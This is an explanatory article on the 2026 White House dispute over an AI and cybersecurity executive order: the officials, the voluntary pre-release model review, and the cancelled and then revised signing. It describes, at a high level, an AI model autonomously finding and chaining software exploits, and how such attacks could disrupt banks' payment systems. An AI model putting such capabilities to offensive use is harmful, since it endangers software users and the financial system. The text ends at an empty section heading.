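# The White House dispute over AI oversight after Trump cancelled the May 2026 executive order

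## The officials, the draft order and the AI model that prompted it

On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity, a few hours before the ceremony. On 2 June he privately signed a revised version that gave the government less time to examine new AI models before their developers shared them with others. His officials kept arguing for months about how closely the government should oversee AI developers.

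The cancellation is well documented. Trump explained it to reporters that day, and Binkley and O'Brien (2026) quoted him for the Associated Press within hours in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*. The draft he declined to sign also leaked, so its text is public. The dispute behind the cancellation is harder to establish, because most accounts come from officials who would not give their names, and some of them presumably had a side to defend.

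### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies, which must follow it because the president heads them. It does not make new law for anyone else, so a private company takes on a new duty only if the president directs an agency to impose one using power Congress has already given that agency.

The boilerplate in the May draft, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, gives a fair idea of the order's limits. The first line based the order on the president's authority under the Constitution and existing laws. Section 5 allowed agencies to act only within those laws and with money that Congress had appropriated, and it gave nobody the right to go to court to enforce the order against the government.

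Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. That order had asked developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with potential military uses, according to Axios in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) concluded that stable AI policy would have to come from Congress, at least while a phone call could change the president's mind.

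### The officials

Trump wanted the AI industry to deliver economic growth and keep the United States ahead of China. He had also promised to undo Biden's safety rules. But Binkley and O'Brien described voters who worried about jobs and electricity bills, and a Republican Party divided over whether to side with those voters or with the industry.

Susie Wiles was Trump's chief of staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, written around the time of the G7 summit, described her as a veteran political strategist who had not usually handled AI day to day. But The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* said she had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months. The two accounts are compatible if her role grew quickly in the spring. Trump announced on 6 November that he was moving her to a different role, according to *Susie Wiles,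 first female White House chief of staff, to leave role* (Phillips, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about the banks, and in April he had called their chief executives to an urgent meeting about the new hacking risk. He had no formal responsibility for AI testing, but one person told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober actor", and Wiles listened when he told her his worries about the financial sector.

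David Sacks, a venture capitalist, coordinated White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency as its "czar" until 26 March. Reuters reported that he left the post that day, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a temporary federal appointment. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory committee of experts from industry and universities. He therefore no longer ran AI policy when his phone call stopped the May signing, although some reports, including Gizmodo's, still gave him the old title. *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, in The Daily Beast, reported that he also kept financial ties to a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI and crypto. Axios' sources named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the aide who continued his approach to AI policy inside the White House.

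Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, advised the president on cybersecurity and coordinated policy on it across the government. He had come from an executive job at the Republican National Committee. His office oversaw the administration's seven-page cyber strategy, published in March, and was involved in the AI order. He lost the job in November, as Matishak reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director. Stephen Miller, by then Trump's chief of staff, had reportedly pushed for the change, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials.

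Pete Hegseth ran the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Emil Michael was his under secretary for research and engineering. Earlier in 2026 their department had declared the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which in effect blacklisted it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Hegseth was publicly contemptuous of the company, but TechCentral.ie reported that senior White House officials counted him and Michael among the "AI hawks", who wanted tighter restrictions on the most dangerous models because they feared China would get hold of them.

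The same officials placed Wiles and Bessent in a middle camp. An official cited in The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation* instead put Cairncross in the middle, between Sacks, who wanted a "hands-off approach", and Hegseth, who found the draft too weak.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had a stake in the dispute because his department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models under agreements with the companies. Axios' sources said he had once been out of favour, partly for straying from the administration's message in television interviews. His standing recovered when he imposed export controls on Anthropic after the June order. He was still in office in December, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify before the Senate Banking Committee on the 17th.

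### Mythos

In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The administration acted accordingly for about a year, and Axios described its first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety efforts. The administration then changed course in response to an AI model.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It is a general-purpose model, and its skill at hacking came from its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. In a few weeks of use, it had found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering and also worked out how to exploit many of them.

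One of these flaws had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The maintainers have patched all of these flaws.

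Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair their own flaws first. A lot of bad code had been protected because few people had the expertise to find such flaws. A model that makes this expertise easy to obtain gives an advantage to whoever gets access first.

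This raised a problem that existing White House policy could not handle, because the government had just blacklisted the company that held the tool. On 17 April Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while the company and the government were still fighting in court over the Pentagon's designation. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Trump adviser said the matter had gone up to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and "start to plot a way forward". Within weeks the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models.

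The government also could not count on one company's restraint for long. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by about the start of May, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. The next developer with such a model might release it to the public.

Axios, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access but no power to block a release. This approach seems to have prevailed early. On 8 May, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) cited people familiar with a draft that would not require government approval for new models. Compulsory approval had therefore been dropped about two weeks before Trump objected to the order on 21 May.

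### The May draft

Gizmodo got the draft order from a source with knowledge of the negotiations, and Politico appears to have published it first. The draft is probably genuine. The order Trump signed in June has the same title, and the lobbying firm BGR, which compared the two in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only two notable differences.

Most of the draft concerned the government's own computers. Section 2 gave officials 30 days to start strengthening the defences of these systems. An interagency committee was responsible for national security systems, the Pentagon for military ones, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, for those of civilian agencies. CISA would issue binding directives to the civilian agencies. It was also to help states, cities and operators of critical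 infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get defensive tools. The federal personnel office had 60 days to widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, and the budget office was to look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein called these measures "about the least controversial thing a government can do" when facing a new threat.

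Section 2 also directed the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws were real, and decide which patches should go out first. Models like Mythos create a need for such a body because, if several organisations use them to scan the same software, its maintainers could face thousands of overlapping reports with no agreed order for dealing with them. It is less clear why the Treasury should run it, since CISA already does related work. Frazier and Rozenshtein guessed that the choice reflected Bessent's large role in AI policy since Mythos.

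The dispute was mainly about section 3 of the draft order, which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design a test and a voluntary review.

The test would measure how capable a model was at cyber operations, and a model above some threshold would become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the agency that handles signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would decide which models qualified after consulting other officials. Neither the test nor the threshold existed yet, and the testing process would be classified, so a company could not have told from the order whether its next model was covered and would have had to ask.

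As a first step, a developer could ask the government whether the review covered a model still under development. If it did, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 90 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government would then jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early so that they could secure critical infrastructure.

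The draft's 90-day period ran until the developer's planned release of the model to the trusted partners, though many summaries describe it as a period before public release. Public release could come later, so a company that used the whole period might have waited more than three months to sell its product. However, the draft set 90 days as a maximum and gave no minimum.

Even so, Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, saw the delay as a drawback, since a company that took part would release its models later than one that did not. They also doubted whether CAISI had enough staff for the work. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, had pointed to a recent stretch in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, the reviewers would have had several models to review at once.

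The trusted partners look much like the group that Anthropic had assembled for Mythos, except that under the draft the government would have helped choose them, based on a secret test. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the arrangement was worthwhile, even though it would let officials favor some firms over others and might leave firms outside the group less prepared for new attacks.

The draft had no provision for a model that turned out to be dangerous. The day before the planned ceremony, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article, that the order would postpone deciding how to handle such a model, and the leaked text confirms this. Her sources also said that Cairncross's office would develop the framework. In the leaked text he was only to be consulted, so her sources either had seen an earlier draft or were simplifying.

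Section 4 asked the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws.

The drafters had also expected critics to call the voluntary review a disguised licensing regime, in which a company may not release a model without the government's permission. They added a clause to section 3 saying that nothing in that section could authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein read this as an explicit bar on the review ever becoming a licence, which slightly overstates the wording. An agency could not have cited section 3 as its authority for a licence, but Congress could still have passed a licensing law, and this president or a later one could have signed a different order. Unless that happened, a company could legally have ignored the whole process, though a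 White House official told The Daily Beast that all the companies had agreed to abide by it.

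## How the 21 May signing was stopped and what reporters established

On Wednesday 20 May the White House asked the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Departments had spent weeks negotiating the text, and officials had briefed the leading AI companies on it. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that many people in Washington thought the order was settled.

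Most of the detail about the next 24 hours comes from two reports. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, by Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), appeared in Politico on Thursday evening. The Washington Post's account has circulated in reprint as *Silicon override* (2026). Both rely mainly on anonymous sources.

### Wednesday night and Thursday morning

Earlier that week three officials involved in drafting the order had briefed Sacks: the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the White House staff secretary Will Scharf and Cairncross. Sacks told them he could live with the order, according to one of the Post's sources, but he pushed for a shorter period of government access to new models. The senior White House official who spoke to Cai and colleagues said officials believed Sacks was generally happy with the order and would support it. They may have mistaken grudging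 acceptance for support. On his podcast that month, Sacks had argued against government approval of models before release, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, though the draft did not require such approval.

The drafters also knew that some companies wanted changes. Three people told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90-day period to 14 days. The invitations went out at such short notice that several chief executives could not attend the signing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send less senior people.

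On Wednesday night Sacks began to raise concerns, including that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. A federal official told the Post that discussions inside the administration went on late that night, and that people still disagreed about how burdensome the order would be. The White House had invited guests to the signing before this disagreement was settled.

Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning. The senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that he did so "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". That official and one other person said Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that pre-release reviews would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China.

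The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. The Hill's *Trump’s last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026) cited people who said the companies got the email notice on Thursday morning, apparently before Trump spoke to reporters. It included an apology for the inconvenience and a promise of details about a future date.

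Trump gave his reasons in the Oval Office, at an event about loosening a federal rule on refrigerants. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he said, without saying which ones. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and he thought the order "could have been a blocker". He said he had postponed it, and the federal official who spoke to the Post said it was "not dead", but many later reports said he had scrapped it.

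On Friday morning, Burns, Miller and Haslett asked Trump for Politico whether any technology executives had expressed qualms (*Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*). Trump answered that he had been hearing concerns but was also seeing them himself, and that he would not approve anything "until it's done properly".

### Who else spoke to Trump

Politico's report centred on Sacks, though one of its sources said some other industry leaders had opposed the order. Other outlets named more people. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* gave most weight to the president's own dislike of regulation. The news site Semafor described a lobbying campaign that worked partly through White House staff.

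| Account | Who stopped the order | When they spoke to Trump | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, for Politico | Sacks, with some other industry leaders also opposed | Sacks on Thursday morning | A senior White House official and two people familiar with the matter |
| *Silicon override*, from the Washington Post | Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | Sacks before the cancellation; Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, according to one person | Three people familiar with the matter, a federal official and a senior administration official |
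| Axios | Trump himself, after talking to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Unnamed people familiar with the discussions |
| Semafor | Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office | No time given | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |

The accounts conflict mainly over the roles of Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, and Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. The Post opened its report by saying that last-minute calls with Sacks and industry leaders, including these two, had helped persuade Trump not to sign. Musk called this false on his social network, X. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote, and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterwards.

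Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but one of the Post's sources supports their account of the timing. This person said Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking with Sacks and other industry leaders, and then spoke by phone to executives, including Musk and Zuckerberg, on Thursday afternoon. Trump had already announced the postponement by then. The Post later added Musk's denial to its article but kept the opening claim about the calls.

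The same source said Trump told his staff after the afternoon calls that the order could not move forward. If so, Trump decided on Thursday morning not to sign that day, and made a second decision in the afternoon that the draft could not go ahead as it stood. Musk and Zuckerberg might have influenced only the second decision. Musk's denial does not rule this out, because he disputed only when the call took place and whether he knew the text. He could have advised Trump against regulating AI without having read the order.

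Axios reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which is harder to reconcile with the denials. Meta and xAI had not responded when Axios published, so it could not include their side. The Post's source gave a more detailed order of events that matched both companies' accounts, so the later time is more likely, unless that source was close to one of the companies.

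Later summaries omitted the disagreement. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* put all three calls before the cancellation and left out the Post's evidence for a later time. It repeated Axios' claim, so it is not independent evidence for the earlier time.

Semafor described a route into the White House that did not depend on phone calls to the president. Its sources said the industry's push worked because Musk and others could appeal to "accelerationists", people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. This would fit what Axios' sources said about Ryan Baasch, the council aide who had continued Sacks's approach, but Semafor did not name any staff members or report whether they took the objections to Trump themselves. Kahn mentioned reported efforts to get Vance's staff to raise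 concerns with the president, which may be a secondhand version of the same story.

The industry was also divided. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had publicly supported working with the government on safe deployment, and a person with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order. Kahn reported that Anthropic had also indicated support. The makers of Mythos and its nearest rival were therefore prepared to accept the review, at least in outline. Cai and colleagues did not identify the companies that wanted the period reduced to 14 days.

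### Whether the call was decisive

White House staff invited five companies on Wednesday to watch the signing, which they would hardly have done if they had known that Trump was unwilling to sign. He cancelled it on Thursday. Politico, the Post and Axios all report that Sacks objected between the invitations and the cancellation, and this timing is the best argument that his call stopped the ceremony.

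It is less clear that Sacks changed Trump's mind, because Trump may not have made a decision beforehand. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Axios reported when Trump first read the draft. If he left it to his staff until Thursday, Sacks may have been the first to describe it to him as a form of regulation, and Trump might have reacted the same way to anyone else who did.

One of Axios' sources said Trump cancelled the order because he "just hates regulation". Much in his record supports this. He had promised to undo Biden's AI safety rules, and his administration was fighting state AI laws. But the source also called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", and so presumably sympathised with its opponents. It suited the opponents for people to think Trump had killed the order on principle, rather than because a former aide had gone around the staff.

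The official who said that Sacks "derailed" the order probably had the opposite interest. Anyone who had helped prepare the ceremony would have found it easier to blame a surprise phone call than to admit that nobody had made sure Trump agreed. Another government official seems to have been guessing when Axios asked for an explanation: "It could be CEOs, or egos in general."

Trump's own words do not show whether others persuaded him to cancel the signing. His stated worry about losing the lead to China matches what Sacks reportedly told him that morning, but it was also the administration's standard line. On the Tuesday, before Sacks had raised his doubts, Vance said at a press briefing that the president wanted to "win the AI race against all other countries", according to Binkley and O'Brien. Trump said on Friday that he was seeing the concerns himself, which one would expect whether he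 had reached his own view or did not want to look as if his donors had told him what to do.

Four people familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that the signing was delayed partly because several chief executives would be absent. That might explain the postponement, but not Trump's complaints about the text. He signed the revised order privately on 2 June, so the executives' attendance was evidently not essential.

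According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles worked with Bessent and Cairncross to revive the proposal in the twelve days after the cancellation, although Sacks at first resisted. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models kept becoming more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Wiles and Bessent present and Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the order that night, and aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning.

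WIRED's sources said there were few substantive changes apart from the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30. Trump gave his approval because he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

Trump signed an order with a 30-day voluntary review, which still gives the government a role in testing AI models. This counts against the idea that he objected to any such role. It also suggests that Sacks's warning about a voluntary system becoming mandatory was not Trump's main concern, since a 30-day review could become mandatory as easily as a 90-day one. The length of the delay had changed and, apparently, so had Trump's beliefs about the companies' attitude.

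Sacks's call most likely stopped the signing on 21 May, and it probably worked because Trump already disliked regulation and Sacks told him the order would hurt an industry Trump wanted to help. Without the call, Trump would probably have signed the draft that afternoon. But the call did not permanently turn him against the review, and he agreed to a shorter one once his staff could show him that enough companies would accept it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had complained the week before that American AI policy was "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last". The June signing partly supports their complaint, although by then the people who talked to him had also changed the text.

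### The Wall Street Journal report

On 16 September the Wall Street Journal covered the cancellation again in a long article on the struggle to influence Trump. The Hindustan Times reprint, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), appeared the next day with a summary line about senior officials who had met "almost daily in recent months" to plan possible guardrails. The claims about how Wiles and Bessent reacted to the May cancellation are second-hand, from The Daily Beast's account of the Journal's findings.

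According to that account, Sacks "broadsided" the two of them with a last-minute phone call that got Trump to drop the order. They then began the near-daily meetings with other officials worried about the lack of safeguards, and eventually persuaded Trump to sign a more limited version. The Daily Beast did not put "broadsided" in quotation marks, so the word may be its own paraphrase.

Much of this had already been reported. In May, Cai and colleagues wrote that the call blindsided some White House staff, and the Post reported that many administration officials were surprised. Burns and colleagues had written that some of the people caught off guard were senior. Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard* only repeated the Post's passage, so it is not a separate source.

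These May reports did not name Wiles or Bessent among the people surprised, but by the end of the month readers could infer that neither was pleased. Officials speaking to Politico placed the two in a middle camp, and TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) summarised Politico's report. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, which drew on the same report, said this camp wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models, roughly as the cancelled order would have arranged. WIRED later credited the pair with reviving the order.

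Others had already described the surprise, but the Journal's report added names and traced the months of meetings back to the cancellation. The surprise is credible, because if Sacks did not tell even his own staff about the call, he is unlikely to have warned the chief of staff. The evidence that Wiles and Bessent were displeased is weaker. It is mostly that they spent the following days trying to reverse the cancellation, which they would not have done if they had been content with it.

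A few details in The Daily Beast's version do not fit the earlier reporting. It said officials had spent months on the order, but the Post, Kahn, and Burns and colleagues all wrote of weeks, and Anthropic had announced Mythos only six weeks before the planned signing. It also said Cairncross joined Wiles and Bessent sometime after the June signing, but he had helped draft the May version, and WIRED reported that he worked with them to revive it. The Daily Beast may have introduced these discrepancies when it retold the Journal's story.

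The anonymous sourcing also makes it hard to know how far the Journal's September report confirms the earlier ones. The senior official who talked to Politico in May could have talked to the Post as well, and to the Journal four months later, so all three newspapers might be relying on one person's memory. By September the two sides were also fighting over a new proposal, a regulator paid for by the industry, which gave officials who favoured it a fresh reason to portray Sacks as someone who ambushed his colleagues. None of this makes the story false, and the basic sequence of events has held up since the day it happened.

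### The White House's claims of unity

In public the White House presented its staff as a single team. Spokeswoman Liz Huston told WIRED that the June order reflected Trump's "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry". Later that month she told Axios that the president's team, including Bessent and Cairncross, "is working closely together". This was probably true of Bessent and Cairncross, who had just rescued the order together, but they could still have been quarrelling with Sacks.

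Reports of a split continued despite the assurances. On 2 September, two weeks before the Journal's article, Curi's *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) described an administration that wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI while it dealt with divisions at home. In mid-September Trump was calling warnings that AI could wipe out humanity a "hoax", which Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) contrasted with the split among his officials. A few days later, Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) relayed New York Times reporting that people inside the administration were debating whether AI could destabilise the economy.

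Nearly all of this again came from anonymous sources. One disagreement was public, and it took place before the cancelled signing. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had suggested publicly that the government might review AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs before they go on sale. Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, Kahn reported. Later reports cast her as a leading advocate of oversight, but here she objected that Hassett's proposal went too far. According to Semafor, the industry found its allies in the council Hassett ran.

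## The case for review made by Bessent and Wiles

Wiles and Bessent wanted the government to have a voluntary first look at new AI models, and the case for this depends on timing. If software maintainers and attackers get a flaw-finding model on the same day, the attackers have the easier job because they need only one flaw that works, while the maintainers have to find the flaws, write patches and get their customers to install them. A head start of a few weeks lets the maintainers do some of this first, so attackers find fewer usable flaws when they get the same model. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* described the hope that companies and agencies could use Mythos this way "before bad actors get access".

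Bessent gave a reason for urgency in a Fox News interview on 3 May, saying that the past month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model" and that other AI companies would follow. If he was right, the government needed an arrangement with all the leading developers, not only Anthropic.

The June order turned part of this into official policy. It committed the government to working with companies to modernise public and private computer systems and "harden them against external threats", according to Sidley's *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier*.

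### From one software flaw to the banking system

Bessent did not explain in the Fox interview how a flaw in one piece of software could endanger the whole banking system, but one can piece together an explanation from the individual steps, which regulators and banks had worried about for years.

The danger starts with software and services that many banks share. In a June letter to Bessent, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited a Federal Reserve working paper's finding that nearly all major financial institutions rely on many of the same cloud providers and cybersecurity firms for critical services. An attacker who used an AI model to find an unknown flaw in one of these services could try to exploit it at many banks at once, before the supplier knew to patch it.

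The attacker would then have to reach the systems that move money. One of the most important is Fedwire, which the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, runs for large transfers. Banks with an account at the Federal Reserve use it to send each other money instantly. The Treasury and a growing number of nonbank firms use it too. An attacker could stop payments by disabling Fedwire itself or the systems that connect several large banks to it.

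Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers, worth more than $283 trillion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mueller's Semafor report, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (2026). It operates 22 hours a day from Monday to Friday, except on holidays (OBA, *Fed announces expanded operating days of payment services*, 2025). The quarter had 61 working days, so Fedwire carried about $4.6 trillion a day, or roughly $210 billion for every hour it was open. The daily figure is close to the average of more than $4.7 trillion given in a July 2025 press release on Business Wire.

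A full-day Fedwire outage would delay about 887,000 transfers averaging more than $5 million each. No money would be lost, and card purchases would still work because they do not go through Fedwire. But suppose a bank expects to receive $2 billion in the morning and owes $2 billion in the afternoon. It would have to borrow the money or miss its payments, and a lender would normally send a loan that large over Fedwire. The banks waiting for the afternoon payments would then have the same problem.

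They could not simply switch to another system. Mueller reported that the few private alternatives cannot handle all the transactions. CHIPS, a network run by a company called The Clearing House, averaged $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CHIPS Payment System Gained 9% in Average Daily Value in 2025*. To take on all of Fedwire's traffic, it would have to carry more than three times its usual value. It also partly depends on Fedwire, which its members use to pay in the money it needs at the start of each day.

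A long outage might also frighten people. Customers cannot easily tell whether a bank has missed a payment because a computer system is down or because it has run out of money. If enough of them assumed it had run out of money and tried to withdraw their deposits, they could cause a healthy bank to fail. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly argued that if the public stopped believing that banks could protect them from AI-driven fraud, the loss of confidence could do as much damage as cyberattacks.

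Early access to models would help only at the start of this sequence, by removing some of the flaws. It would not give banks another way to pay each other. According to Mueller, banks had been working on that problem with the Treasury and the Fed for years before Mythos.

### The April meetings

Mueller's unnamed sources said Bessent sought a larger role in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Fed's payment systems. She did not date the warnings, so they may have come before or after the government learned about Mythos. The Treasury did not comment. The banks knew the payment systems well, but they also had a commercial interest in stressing how fragile the systems were. They had been warning that it was risky to give nonbanks access, and some nonbanks compete with them for customers.

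On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, met the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) listed the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those they summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Regulators classify all of these banks as systemically important, meaning one bank's failure could threaten the wider financial system. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

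Bloomberg's account came from anonymous sources, but two officials later confirmed the meeting publicly. Hassett told Fox News that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). On 3 May, Bessent said the meeting had been "less dramatic" than it seemed. Most of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings, which may partly explain the short notice.

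Officials could prepare so quickly because Anthropic, according to a source cited by RTÉ, had briefed senior officials on Mythos's abilities before announcing the model. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks about Mythos the same week, so the concern was not limited to Bessent or to American politics.

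Ten days later, on 17 April, Wiles and Bessent met Amodei at the White House. Axios' sources said both sides wanted to keep Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon separate from its dealings with the rest of the government. They expected the next steps to concern how other departments would work with Mythos. The Treasury and several other agencies wanted access to the model. A source familiar with Bessent's thinking said he understood that Anthropic was a private company but believed "there is a role for government to play here".

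Both the White House and Anthropic called the meeting productive. The White House said the participants had discussed "the balance between advancing innovation and ensuring safety", language close to what Bessent used later. But one official complained to Axios that Anthropic was successfully using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon and benefited from having a tool that other departments wanted. The complaint therefore has some force, though the flaws that Mythos found were still real.

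### Bessent as advocate, Wiles as organiser

Bessent made most of the public case for review. In the Fox interview he spoke of "a very important calculus here between innovation and safety" and said Americans should be concerned about AI-driven hacks of their bank accounts. In late June he told the Economic Club of New York that he was "one of the point people on our AI policy" and thought about AI every day. According to Mueller, he again described a difficult calculus between innovation and safety and said the aim was to find a balance that kept the United States ahead of China.

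Bessent's remarks are compatible with almost any policy, including one with no review at all. His actions behind the scenes are better evidence of how seriously he took the danger. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to officials, he was privately alarmed by the slow response to Mythos and the possible risks to critical infrastructure and the financial system, and that this brought him into conflict with Cairncross. The report appeared the morning after Trump cancelled the signing and cited several officials and other people familiar with the matter. A month later, Mueller described the same concern about the financial system and credited Bessent with steering the administration away from a hands-off approach.

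Axios reported that he was also the point of contact when Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models.

Wiles said less about the substance. On 6 May she wrote on X that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity, as Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. This would have reassured companies that worried the government might favour some developers over others, but it was not an argument for reviewing models.

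Wiles contributed mainly by bringing people together and getting them to make decisions. She helped reopen contact with Anthropic after Bessent told her about the risk to the financial sector. When the May draft collapsed, she took charge of the officials trying to revive it, aides told WIRED for *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. The Information also described her as directing the work of the departments and agencies involved in AI policy.

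The June order gave Wiles a part in deciding which models counted as covered frontier models and put Bessent's Treasury Department in charge of the clearinghouse, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS took the Treasury's leadership as a sign of how much importance the administration placed on protecting the financial sector. But it pointed out that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the national cyber director's office, which have much of the government's cybersecurity expertise, had only consulting roles.

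Bessent and Wiles had similar roles in July in the plan for an industry-funded regulator. Bessent had helped develop it and Wiles was reviewing it, according to anonymous sources in a Claims Journal report (2026).

Bessent's reasons for wanting a review are therefore clearer than Wiles's. She may have shared his fear for the banks, or thought mainly about the political damage a serious attack would do to Trump. The reports show that she listened to Bessent and acted on what he told her, which is consistent with either motive.

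### Talks with China

Like Sacks, Bessent wanted to stay ahead of China, but he cited the rivalry as a reason the government had to be involved. "Imagine if China or some non-state actor were ahead of us," he said on Fox. He added that the government's job was to maintain safety while letting AI companies grow and innovate.

The aides who spoke to WIRED around the beginning of June said he was also expected to take a leading role in negotiating AI rules with China. They mentioned this alongside his meetings with Amodei and other AI executives about a way forward in the US. WIRED did not report any of them saying that the talks depended on having an American framework first.

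Bessent's two jobs are still plausibly connected in practice. A negotiator who wanted China to test its most dangerous models, or to keep them from criminals, would be in a weak position if the United States had no such arrangement of its own. The talks could also cover Chinese models, which no American review can reach because their developers have no reason to submit them to Washington. This connection is an inference from his holding both jobs, and it gives only modest support to the case for review.

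### The evidence of danger to banks

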